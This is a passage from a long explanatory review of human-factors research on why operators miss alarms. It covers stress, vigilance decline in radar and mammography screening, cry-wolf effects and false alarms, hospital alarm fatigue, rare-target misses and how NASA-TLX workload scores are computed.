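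The researchers suspect that the stressed people were using some of their attention to watch for social threats, such as more negative feedback. If so, none of the three accounts fits in its simplest form. Narrowed attention and extra effort should both protect a person's main task, but people got worse at this task even though it was the only one they had. Their attention may have narrowed onto the threat instead. In that case, the operator with the manager behind her could do worse on both the reactor and the tank.

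*Flexible processing of distractor stimuli under stress* reports two experiments in which some participants first went through the Trier Social Stress Test, where people give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of evaluators. All participants then responded to targets that each followed a distractor, which was sometimes a useful clue to the target. Stressed and unstressed participants did not differ significantly in how they adjusted their responses to the usefulness of the clue. The only sign of narrowed attention was in the brain's electrical activity as people prepared to respond, which the distractor influenced less in the stressed group. Participants did not have to report the distractor, so the experiments did not test whether they would notice an alarm.

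Nicole and colleagues added stressors to a job more like an operator's. They had 120 people monitor a system, handle radio messages and manage resources on a computer. In the hardest scenario, 40 people worked under time pressure alone, 40 also heard a distracting noise, and 40 also had an evaluator present. People rated their stress and workload higher in this scenario than in the easy ones, but neither the noise nor the evaluator detectably changed the ratings.

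One might expect this if the task is the main source of stress, as Hancock and Warm argued. The noise and the evaluator could also have been too mild to matter. Either way, the experiment can't show the effect of stress without added workload, because all three groups were under time pressure. Nicole and colleagues also analysed only ratings, heart rate and breathing, so the results don't show whether anyone missed more signals.

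People who reported more stress also reported more workload (correlation 0.795). Nicole and colleagues averaged each person's ratings across the scenarios, so part of this correlation may come from people who give high ratings to everything. Still, a researcher who asks about only one of the two will have trouble telling which is associated with missed alarms.

The opening premise is therefore much better supported for workload than for stress. There is some evidence that stress makes people less accurate at their main task, but none of these experiments measured responses to an alarm that interrupted other work.

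### The noise that reduced misses

One Dutch experiment seems to show that a stressor can make people miss less. Twenty people watched a new letter appear every two seconds and pressed one of two buttons to show whether it matched the letter two places earlier. In half of the two-minute runs, bursts of 85-decibel noise accompanied two-thirds of the letters.

| | Quiet runs | Noisy runs |
|---|---|---|
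| Letters with no response, out of 60 | 1.08 | 0.79 |
| Peaks in skin conductance | 8.68 | 9.81 |
| Median stress rating | 31.3 | 31.9 |
| Words recalled about 20 minutes after learning, out of 12 | 10.05 | 9.42 |

All four differences were statistically significant. People in the noisy runs were no slower and no less accurate when they did respond, so they weren't pressing buttons at random. But the effects were small. With noise, people failed to respond to about one fewer letter every three or four runs, and the median stress rating barely changed, so the noise may have increased arousal without causing much stress.

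The researchers suggest that people were inattentive in the quiet runs and that the noise made them more alert, which would put them on the left of the inverted U. Skipping breakfast lowered people's heart rate and skin conductance, and they tended to miss more letters, which gives this explanation some support, though the increase fell just short of statistical significance. However, the researchers inferred people's position on the curve from their performance, which is the circular reasoning that the National Research Council objected to. People also rated the task as more than "rather effortful", even without the noise. And the noise made them worse at remembering a list of words, so the same noise would have to be on the good side of the curve for one task and on the bad side for another.

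The noise could also have helped for a reason unrelated to arousal. Each burst came at the same moment as a letter, and people process sounds faster than sights, so the burst may have cued them to respond. The experimenters could have checked this by seeing whether people also missed fewer of the letters that came without a burst, but they counted misses only over whole runs.

The experimenters did look at brain responses to the silent letters separately. The P300, the brain wave that shrank when students missed tones in the landing task, rose from 3.81 to 5.34 microvolts for target letters, which suggests that people were more attentive throughout the noisy runs. However, the experimenters measured the highest point of each averaged wave, and the noisy runs had only a third as many silent letters to average. An average of fewer recordings is more jagged and tends to have a higher peak, so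 some of the increase may be an artefact.

Even if the noise did make people more attentive, the experiment does not show that a stressed operator would catch more alarms. The letters were the participants' only task, so the experiment could not test whether they would miss a second signal. Narrowed attention or extra effort could each improve performance on a main task while making a secondary alarm easier to miss.

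Noise can also impair performance for reasons other than stress. *The relation of neuroticism to physiological and behavioral stress responses* reports that a startling sound made people worse at a task that required sustained attention, and that the effect appeared to be independent of their bodily stress, as measured by skin conductance and heart rate variability. A rise in skin conductance is therefore weak evidence about whether a person will do better or worse, which limits its use in forecasting misses. The Dutch participants knew in advance which runs would be noisy, which may have made the sound less disruptive.

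### Forty minutes of watching

Many monitoring jobs involve long periods in which little happens. *Effects of sensory modality and task duration on performance, workload, and stress* (2004) suggests that these periods can be stressful. People spent 40 minutes either watching or listening for changes in the duration of a signal. Their overall workload scores on the NASA-TLX were mid-range, and their frustration rose steadily. They also became more stressed according to the Dundee Stress State Questionnaire, which covers mood, motivation and thoughts during a task.

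The people who listened began to recover from the stress towards the end, while the people who watched did not. The listeners also detected signals more accurately, although the experimenters had made the two versions equally difficult for alert people. Both groups rated their workload similarly despite the difference in stress. Stress may have made the watchers miss signals, but they may instead have become stressed because they were struggling to detect the signals, or the visual display may have caused both problems.

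The vigilance decrement is a fall in detection, or a slowing of responses, over the course of a session. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to the Second World War. A 1944 Royal Air Force report found that radar operators detected fewer submarines after 30 minutes on watch and fewer aircraft after 45. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had RAF observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance fell after half an hour, and he recommended 30-minute shifts for work that needs constant vigilance. Many laboratory studies have since found a similar decline, especially when events come quickly or people must compare each event with one they remember.

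### Tired, bored or more cautious

One explanation for the decline is that sustained attention uses up mental resources faster than people can replace them. This would explain why fast events make the decline worse and why a break often helps. Another is that monitoring is so monotonous that people's minds wander. The middling workload scores fit both explanations. Keeping one's mind on something dull takes effort, so a bored person could give the same ratings as an overworked one. The benefit of breaks doesn't show which explanation is right, because breaks relieve both tiredness and boredom. A better test is to give people an extra task, which should make a tired observer perform worse but could make a bored one perform better.

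A third possibility is that people see the signals as well as before but need more evidence to respond. Suppose an observer begins a watch by catching 80% of signals and raising a false alarm on 10% of the other events. Half an hour later, the observer catches 65% of signals.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Later, if less able to tell signals apart | 65% | 10% | 1.67 | 0.45 |
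| Later, if more cautious | 65% | 4% | 2.14 | 0.68 |

As with Ruth and Omar, the two later cases can be told apart only by their false alarms. An observer who has become more cautious may have learned during the watch that signals are rare, and rest would not necessarily change that. More frequent test signals, or a reminder of the consequences of a miss, might help more.

Hancock (2013) goes further in *In Search of Vigilance*, arguing that the decline in vigilance is an appropriate response to being made to keep watch under poor conditions. He compares it to an iatrogenic disease, one caused by medical treatment, because experimenters impose an unnatural task and then treat people's adaptation to it as a limit on human ability. He therefore holds designers, not operators, responsible for improvement, and says that well-designed work should not require such monitoring.

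If he is right, the decline should shrink or disappear when people set their own pace and care about the outcome. Breast screening is a good test of this because experts read long series of mammograms (breast X-rays), choose when to take breaks, and know that a mistake could lead to a woman's death.

### A million mammograms

In England, two experts examine each woman's mammograms. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial at 46 screening centres, with 360 experts and 1,194,147 women. The computer presented each batch of mammograms to the two experts in either the same order or opposite orders. If experts become less vigilant as they go through a batch, two experts reading in the same order will both be least vigilant for the same women. Two experts reading in opposite orders should find more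 cancers between them, because a woman who comes last for one comes first for the other.

The experts did not find significantly more cancers when they read in opposite orders. They found cancer in 0.88% of women that way and in 0.87% when they read in the same order. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.02 percentage points fewer to 0.04 points more, which excludes the 0.05-point gain the trial was designed to detect. The experts were also no more likely to disagree with each other when they read in opposite orders.

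This is weaker evidence against a vigilance decrement than the size of the trial suggests. The experts recalled 6.4% of women for further tests at the first position in a batch but only 4.6% at the 40th, yet changing the order made no detectable difference to the overall recall rate or to how often the experts disagreed. The trial could therefore have missed a change in detection as well. Following each expert through the batch is a more direct test, and it showed almost no change in the odds of detecting a cancer between the first case and the 40th.

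Batches were short, with a median of 35 women, and a batch of 40 takes 20 to 30 minutes. The 2024 study by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used data from the same trial to follow experts through as many as 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most of them over two hours. It also counted cancers found within three years of screening to estimate how many the experts had missed. Sensitivity to cancer did not fall significantly, but the average time per woman fell from 73.7 seconds to 55.1, and the recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24%. In a programme that screens two million women a year, that would mean 28,400 fewer recalls a year.

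Taylor-Phillips and colleagues ruled out two other explanations for the fall in recall rate. Easier cases at the end can't be the reason, because the rate fell for both experts even when they read the same batch in opposite orders. The pattern also doesn't come from faster, less cautious experts choosing longer sessions, because the rate fell within sessions of every length. But the experts decided for themselves when to stop and could take a break if they felt too tired to continue. The study therefore shows that experts can work for a long time when they choose to, but it doesn't show that they could safely be required to.

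"No significant fall" is also compatible with a modest one. The study's estimated odds of detecting a cancer are multiplied by 0.998 for every five further women (confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008), which compounds to a fall of about 4% over 100 women. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues contrast their study with one of 610,104 women in Norway that found a significant fall in detection, but the estimates from the two countries are very close.

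| Change over about 100 women | England | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 4% fewer (interval: 11% fewer to 2% more) | 5% fewer |
| Recalls | 21% fewer (all recalls) | 19% fewer (false positives only) |

Both sets of figures are consistent with experts adopting a stricter criterion, meaning that they require more evidence before recalling a woman. They would then recall far fewer healthy women and miss a few more cancers, because most healthy women they recall have only faint signs of disease. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues propose this explanation, and their measurements of d′ and the criterion support it. They also suggest that experts spend less time searching each image. In Norway, faster reading accounted for 17% of the fall in detection.

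Whether this counts as an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to recall a healthy woman. If the English estimate holds over 200 women, the odds of detecting a cancer fall by about 8%. Among two million women, a single expert would miss roughly 1,300 cancers at the end of a long session that they would have caught at the start, compared with 28,400 fewer recalls. The true number of missed cancers could be zero, and a second expert would catch some of them, but it is too early to call the change harmless.

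### Which workplaces resemble the laboratory

The screening results partly support Hancock's objection. Laboratory studies predicted a large loss of sensitivity within half an hour, but this did not occur. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues point out that mammograms are more varied than the displays in most vigilance experiments, that the experts are motivated to find disease, and that a mammogram stays on the screen until the expert has made a decision. A brief signal on a radar screen can disappear before the operator responds to it.

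An alarm in a control room is closer to the radar signal in this respect, because events in the plant determine when it sounds and the operator can't postpone it. The breast screening studies are therefore better evidence about people who work through a queue at their own pace than about people who wait for alarms.

Other field evidence is sparse. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues count 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in the medical database Medline, but they found only four studies from real workplaces before their own. Two are the Norwegian study and the wartime radar report, which gave few details of its methods. The third followed 16 radar operators and found no decline when researchers mixed simulated aircraft into live traffic. The fourth compared airport baggage screeners who worked for 20 minutes with screeners who could work for up to an hour and take breaks when they liked,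 and found that both groups detected the same percentage of simulated threats.

Despite this, some rules require frequent breaks. Staff in English cervical screening have had to take one every 10 to 15 minutes, and European baggage screeners every 20 to 30. Such breaks may even worsen performance if they interrupt people who are working well. In breast screening, experts recalled more healthy women for further tests just after a break, particularly a long one.

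The effect of a long session may depend on how demanding the work is and who is doing it. *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs*, a news item from the Radiological Society of North America, describes research on a newer kind of breast scan that produces hundreds of images instead of four and is more tiring to read. The results suggest that fatigue affects radiologists differently depending on their experience.

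The baggage study offers more direct evidence that workload matters. Its 22 screeners showed little sign of declining performance over time when bags arrived at a low or medium rate, but their performance did decline when the rate was high. The sample is small and the result needs replication, but it suggests that long watches harm performance most when people are already busy. Experiments that vary only the workload or only the length of the session could therefore underestimate how many signals people miss when both are high.

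## False alarms and the choice not to respond

People can also hear an alarm, have time to respond, and still ignore it because most earlier alarms were false. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, and making the alarm louder won't fix it. This effect is the main alternative to the explanation that busy people fail to notice alarms.

Ignoring an alarm can be a reasonable policy even if it sometimes means missing a real problem. It depends on how often the alarm is right, how much harm a missed problem does, and what else the operator could be doing.

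### How an accurate alarm can be wrong most of the time

Suppose a sensor tests a pump 10,000 times, and the pump has a fault in 1% of the tests. The alarm sounds in 95% of the tests with a fault and in 5% of the tests without one.

| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | 95 | 5 |
| No fault | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms are true, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is 16%. If b is the share of occasions with a fault, H the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, the general formula is:

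PPV = bH ÷ [bH + (1 − b)F]

Even if the alarm caught every fault, its PPV (the share of alarms that are true) would rise only to 17%. Halving the false-alarm rate would raise the PPV to 28%, but the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1% for half of the alarms to be true.

The alarm is still informative. When it sounds, the chance of a fault rises from 1% to 16%, and when it is silent, the chance falls to about one in 1,900. But the operator hears five false alarms for every true one. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) note in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that designers typically make alarms sensitive because they assume that misses do more harm than false alarms. This can produce a very high rate of useless alerts. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that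 62% of collision alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in en route air traffic control were nuisances.

### When ignoring an alarm costs less than checking it

Let C be the cost of checking an alarm and M the harm from a fault that nobody catches. Assume that a check always reveals the fault in time to prevent the harm. Ignoring an alarm then costs PPV × M on average, so it is cheaper than checking when:

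PPV × M < C

Suppose a missed fault takes ten minutes to fix and a check takes one minute. When the operator is busy, a minute away from the main task creates an extra minute of work later, so the check effectively takes two minutes.

| Share of alarms that are true | Average cost of ignoring one | Cheaper choice when quiet | Cheaper choice when busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 minutes | Ignore | Ignore |
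| 16% | 1.6 minutes | Check | Ignore |
| 50% | 5 minutes | Check | Check |

The heavier workload changes whether it is better to respond only for the alarm that is true 16% of the time. If people weigh the consequences in roughly this way, extra work should have little effect on how they respond to alarms they trust or already ignore, and a large effect on how they respond to those in between.

The choice depends just as much on the consequences of a miss. If a missed fault loses 1,000 minutes instead of ten, ignoring alarms saves the busy operator time only if fewer than one in 500 is true. The person who decides whether to check may also not be the one harmed by a miss. Each check takes up a nurse's time, but a miss harms the patient, so a policy that makes sense to a busy nurse may be bad for the hospital.

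### Responding to some alarms and not others

In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), 256 students acted as operators of a chemical plant across four experiments. An automatic quality check showed a red light when it judged a container of the product to be faulty and a green light otherwise. The students had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass, while also doing sums to order chemicals. They gained two points for each correct decision about a container and lost two for each wrong one. The experimenters kept the check's accuracy constant and varied only how common faulty containers were, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the red lights were correct.

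In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check whether a red light was a true alarm. Under the experiment's scoring, they would score highest by ignoring every red light if fewer than half were true and responding to every one if more than half were. According to Manzey and colleagues, earlier work by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that most people instead match their response rate to the alarm's reliability. Matching scores lower because it leads to more wrong decisions. If 30% of alarms are true, a person who responds to a random 30% of them will be right 58% of the time, while a person who ignores them all will be right 70% of the time.

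On average, the students' response rates did seem to match the share of red lights that were true. When 10% of the lights were true, students responded to about 16% of them in the second half of the experiment. But individuals varied widely. Of the 35 students for whom half or fewer of the red lights were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of the red lights, 16 responded to some, and three responded to all or nearly all. So if ten control room operators respond to half of the alarms overall, all ten could partly trust the alarm, or five could trust it while the other five ignore it.

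### What changes when people can check

In the other three experiments, students could inspect a container before deciding. The inspection always gave the right answer, but it stopped them from working on their other tasks.

| Experiment | Students | Time to check | Other tasks | When 10% of alarms were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No check possible | 1 | Most alarms ignored |
| 2 | 80 | About 8 seconds | 1 | Almost all checked |
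| 3 | 60 | About 14 seconds | 1 | Most checked |
| 4 | 60 | About 8 seconds | 2 | Most ignored |

Letting people check the alarms nearly eliminated the cry-wolf effect. In the second experiment, 32 students received alarms that were true 10% or 30% of the time, and only two ignored more than half of the alarms.

The students checked alarms too often to maximize their scores. They could earn a little over one point from the ordering task in eight seconds, while checking an alarm that was true 10% of the time gained them only 0.4 points on average, by removing a one-in-ten chance of losing two points instead of gaining two. They were much more willing to risk obeying a false alarm, and when 90% of alarms were true, they sent most containers for rework without checking. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people would rather make a mistake by obeying an alarm than by ignoring it, although the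 story about a chemical plant may also have made misses seem worse than their effect on the score.

When checking took longer, students checked slightly less often overall, but the cry-wolf effect did not return. A third task brought it back, but only among students with the least reliable alarms. Three of the 12 students in that group ignored more than 90% of alarms, while students whose alarms were true at least 30% of the time rarely ignored any.

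This pattern is good evidence that the extra work affected whether students chose to respond. If the third task had simply stopped them from seeing the red light, they should have missed more alarms at every level of reliability. Part of the effect of distrust may still have come from students looking at the light less often. The groups were small, and the experiments being compared used different students. Also, if students responded less simply because checking took more effort, a longer check should have had a larger effect than it did.

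### Where workload makes distrust worse

Other experiments found that people ignore unreliable alarms more when they are busy. According to Manzey and colleagues, Bliss and Dunn (2000) found that a heavier workload from other tasks strengthened the cry-wolf effect when many alarms were false.

In *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, Bustamante and Bliss (2005) gave 30 students an engine alarm much like the one in the pump example, with 18 true alarms and 82 false ones in half an hour. The students responded to 51% of alarms when the workload was low and 40% when it was high. High workload came at both the beginning and the end of the session, so tiredness is unlikely to explain the difference.

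The scoring gave the students only a slight incentive to check these alarms. Checking a true alarm and fixing the fault earned three points, and ignoring it lost three. Checking a false alarm earned nothing overall, and ignoring it earned one. With this scoring, checking is better if more than one alarm in seven (14%) is true, and 18% were. The advantage was only about a quarter of a point per alarm, so doing even slightly worse on their other tasks could cancel it out. However, the experiment can't show how many of the unanswered alarms the students chose to ignore and how many they failed to notice.

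Bustamante and Bliss also tested a graded alarm, which sounded a "danger" signal that was true 88% of the time and a "warning" signal that was true 5% of the time. Students responded to 80% of true alarms with the graded system and 56% with the ordinary one, and the gap was wider when they were busy. They also responded to half as many false alarms with the graded system. It replaced a hundred doubtful alarms with 16 that were clearly worth checking and 84 that, under this scoring, were not. But four of the 18 real faults came with the "warning" signal, so anyone who always ignored that signal would miss them.

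Workload had the opposite effect on distrust in Wickens and Colcombe's study. In it, 24 student pilots kept a cursor on target with a joystick while an automatic alert helped them watch for aircraft on a collision course. The alert made equal numbers of misses and false alarms for half of the pilots, and four false alarms for every miss for the other half. The alert with more false alarms slowed pilots' responses by about a second when the joystick task was easy, but not when it was hard.

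Both versions of the alert were true at least 70% of the time, so the pilots had little reason to ignore either. Those with the balanced alert were also slower when the joystick task was hard, so the extra work may have caused most of the delay that distrust would have added. Pilots who used the alert with more false alarms were much better at telling conflicts from non-conflicts. Their tracking error was also 11% lower, perhaps because they could trust that there was no conflict when the alert was silent and spend less time watching the traffic. Wickens and Colcombe can't fully explain the improvement in detection, and they warn against assuming the same benefits for alerts that are true less than half the time.

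Outside the laboratory, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 collision alerts and found that 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded, and they could check each alert against the aircraft on their radar displays, like the students who could inspect the containers.

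### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Hospital staff use the term "alarm fatigue" for slow or missing responses after many alarms. The term mostly describes a behaviour, although the word "fatigue" suggests a cause. Nurses may respond this way because they are worn out or because they have learned which alarms to ignore.

In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. An alarm was "nonactionable" if it required no treatment or consultation, even when the reading was correct. Only 12.9% of alarms about patients' conditions in intensive care, and 1.0% on a general ward, required action. The researchers then measured how long nurses took to look in on a patient when a potentially critical alarm sounded and no clinician was in the room.

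| Nonactionable alarms from that patient in the past two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three-quarters answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three-quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

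A statistical model of the same data shows response times rising steadily, from 2.8 to 8.5 minutes in intensive care and from 7.7 to 15.6 minutes on the ward. In the raw ward data, however, the median response was slightly faster for the noisiest patients than for the quietest. Nurses took nearly an hour or more to answer a quarter of the alarms from the noisiest patients. This looks more like nurses neglecting some alarms than responding more slowly to all of them, although the noisiest patients had only 58 alarms.

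These figures can't separate fatigue from learning. Fatigue should increase with the number of alarms a nurse has heard, while learning should depend on the share that proved unimportant. On a ward where 99 alarms in 100 need no action, a patient who produces more alarms will almost certainly produce more unimportant ones. A nurse might respond slowly to such a patient because she is tired of the noise, or because she has learned that the child keeps kicking off the sensor.

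A patient who sets off 80 alarms in two hours may be sicker than average and may already have taken up much of the nurse's time. Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses and patients to adjust for illness or workload, and they say their findings are consistent with alarm fatigue but do not prove it.

A larger study at the same hospital found some evidence that nurses had learned to predict which alarms mattered. According to a news item in Becker's Hospital Review, only 50 of the 11,745 alarms in 551 hours of video were actionable. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that nurses took several minutes to respond to a typical alarm but less than a minute on average for an actionable one. They also responded more slowly if a relative was at the bedside, perhaps because they expected the relative to call for help.

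That evidence may be partly circular. In the 2015 study, an alarm counted as actionable if it led to treatment or consultation, or should have. If the later study used the same definition, a quick response could have made an alarm more likely to count as actionable. Other findings fit fatigue or workload better. Nurses responded slightly more slowly with every hour of a shift, and faster when they had only one patient.

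*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) found a similar selectivity in 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals. Staff typically confirmed severe alarms in 11 seconds and less severe ones in 132. An extra 100 alarms an hour added about 0.8 seconds for severe alarms and 21 seconds for less severe ones. Those are increases of 7% and 16% over the usual response times, so the contrast is smaller in relative terms. Staff seem to keep responding quickly to the most urgent alarms when alarms are frequent, which is sensible triage. Johansson and colleagues couldn't tell which alarms were false, so they couldn't test whether distrust played a part.

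An experiment that changes the alarms directly may still change several things at once. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues, 2018), 30 nurses and nursing assistants cared for mannequins. Half heard 18 alarms, eight of them actionable, and the rest heard the same eight with only three others. Those who heard fewer alarms rated their workload lower and responded to 87% of alarms, compared with 69% in the other group. But removing seven nuisance alarms also raised the share of actionable alarms from 44% to 73%, so the higher response rate could be due to the lower workload, the smaller number of alarms or the larger actionable share. The response rate also counted nuisance alarms, so it would have risen even if both groups had answered the same actionable ones.

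Interviews suggest that staff fail to respond to alarms for several reasons. The 27 intensive care nurses in *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) described newcomers who did not realise that an alarm was sounding beside them, experienced nurses who chose to ignore minor alarms, and colleagues who had become numb to all alarms. Zhu and colleagues attribute alarm fatigue to overload, but they designed the study around a theory of cognitive load, so this isn't an independent finding. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some clinicians reported less fatigue from useless alerts because they did not rely on them, so complete distrust can apparently spare people the effort of deciding whether to respond.

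*The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 articles in which nurses blamed high workload, false alarms or desensitisation for their failure to respond to alarms. Such reports show that the problem is common, but people may not know why they failed to respond to an alarm, especially one they never noticed.

### Reminders that doctors have seen before

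Clinical software logs every alert and every click, so it gives researchers a more complete record. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. These went to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York.

The researchers compared two explanations for why clinicians accept fewer alerts. If overload was responsible, clinicians should accept fewer alerts when they had more work, more complex work or more uninformative alerts. If the cause was desensitisation, meaning people respond less to an alert the more often they have seen it, clinicians should accept a new alert most often early on and less often after that.

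Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or visits made no detectable difference. Of the six new reminders with enough data, only one had acceptance that peaked early and then declined. That reminder was about flu vaccination, and many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

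Ancker and colleagues conclude that their results favour overload, but they counted repeated reminders as a sign of overload. Clinicians may instead have ignored repeats because they had already considered the advice and rejected it. They overrode 88% of repeats for the same patient when they had overridden the first reminder, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. A patient who refuses a vaccine in March will often refuse it in June, so a doctor may override the second reminder without being tired.

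The finding about workload is also weaker than it sounds, because the number of visits per year mainly distinguishes clinicians who work many hours at the clinic from those who work few. It doesn't measure how rushed anyone was when a reminder appeared. The evidence against desensitisation comes from only six reminders. Ancker and colleagues mention another study in which doctors' response rate to alerts asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

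Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts overall, but nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept one, even after adjustment for patient complexity. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may follow guidelines more closely or have less training in pharmacology. Either difference would affect how much weight they give an alert rather than how overloaded they are.

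### Why people miss rare targets

When real problems are rare, the people checking for them also tend to miss a larger share of them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the classic experiment, in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in images. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Similar effects occur with mammograms, baggage X-rays and road hazards, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible.

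The usual explanation is mostly a shift in criterion, meaning that people who rarely find a target need stronger evidence before they report one. Suppose a searcher misses 7% of targets and raises false alarms on 7% of images without a target, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 2.95. If rarer targets make the searcher stricter but no less able to recognise them, and the miss rate rises to 30%, the false-alarm rate should fall to 0.8%.

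| 10,000 bags, 100 with a weapon | Weapons found | Harmless bags flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion for common targets | 93 | 693 |
| Criterion for rare targets | 70 | about 75 |

Missing a weapon is much worse than opening a harmless bag, so airports want screeners to use a more lenient criterion than they naturally adopt when weapons are this rare. If the two errors were equally bad, even the stricter criterion would be too lenient.

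*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of how feedback influences the effect, which it treats as a shift in criterion. Feedback could matter because it teaches people how rare the targets are. Researchers still disagree about the details. People may stop searching too soon, but *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* argues that, at least in moving displays, they instead set a higher threshold for treating something as a target.

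Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a more serious challenge in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They measured how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets that appeared on 10% or 50% of trials. If inattention causes most of the misses, reminding people of the stakes may help less than keeping them engaged. It is hard to tell inattention from a choice not to respond by looking only at misses, and false alarms help little when they are already close to zero.

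In the chemical plant experiments, an inspection always gave the right answer, but cross-checking is less reliable when faults are rare. In practice, a person who investigates an alarm may have to find a subtle fault that is usually absent. Rarity makes most alarms false, and it can also make the checker more likely to overlook the fault behind a true one.

### Telling distrust, habituation and overload apart

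Distrust is a belief that an alarm is probably false. Habituation is a fading reaction to a repeated alarm, whether or not the alarm has been reliable. Overload is a shortage of attention or time. All three reduce responses, but changes in the alarms or the work should affect each one differently.

| Change | If distrust is the cause | If habituation is the cause | If overload is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
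| The same number of alarms, but more of them true | More responses | Little change | Little change |
| A new sound with the same reliability | Little change | More responses for a while | Little change |
| Good evidence that the alarm is now more accurate | More responses immediately | Little change | Little change |
| Less other work | More responses to doubtful alarms only | Little change | More responses to trusted and doubtful alarms |

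The predictions about reducing workload depend on the earlier cost calculation. The fourth experiment by Manzey and colleagues fits the prediction for distrust. Researchers could also interrupt people just after an unanswered alarm and ask whether they had noticed it. If they remember the alarm and can explain why it didn't matter, they chose not to respond, though perhaps the choice was poor. If they don't remember it, they may have been overloaded or habituated, and changing the sound or workload could help show which.

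Adding two groups to the mannequin experiment would separate distrust from the effect of too many alarms. The existing groups heard eight actionable alarms out of 18 and eight out of 11. The new groups would hear 13 out of 18 and five out of 11. If distrust is the main cause, people should answer a larger proportion of the actionable alarms when about 73% of all alarms are actionable than when about 45% are, regardless of the total. If the number of alarms is the main cause, people who hear 11 should answer a larger proportion than people who hear 18, regardless of the percentage that are actionable. Actionable alarms take longer to deal with, so the experimenters would have to adjust the other nursing tasks to keep the total work the same for groups that hear the same number of alarms.

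## Can ratings and skin conductance forecast a missed alarm?

A supervisor who knew an operator was about to miss an alarm could repeat it, take over some of the work or send a colleague to help. To know this, the supervisor would need a measure that changes before the miss. Two popular candidates are the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire and skin conductance. Both usually change when a task becomes harder, but this doesn't mean either can forecast a particular miss.

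### How the NASA-TLX turns six answers into one score

NASA researchers developed the questionnaire in the 1980s. A person rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration from 0 to 100, usually straight after a task. The performance scale is reversed, so 0 means perfect and 100 means very poor.

In the weighted version, the person also looks at each of the 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it. *An Empirical and Subjective Model of Upper Extremity Fatigue Under Hypogravity*, a study of work in simulated low gravity, used this version. Suppose an operator in the formaldehyde plant gives these answers after struggling to control the reactor's temperature:

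| Scale | Rating | Weight | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 90 | 5 | 450 |
| Performance | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Effort | 70 | 2 | 140 |
| Frustration | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Total | 350 | 15 | 1,090 |

Her weighted score is 1,090 ÷ 15, or 72.7. Her unweighted or "raw" score is the average, 350 ÷ 6, or 58.3. The weighted score is higher mainly because it gives no weight to physical demand, which she rated very low.

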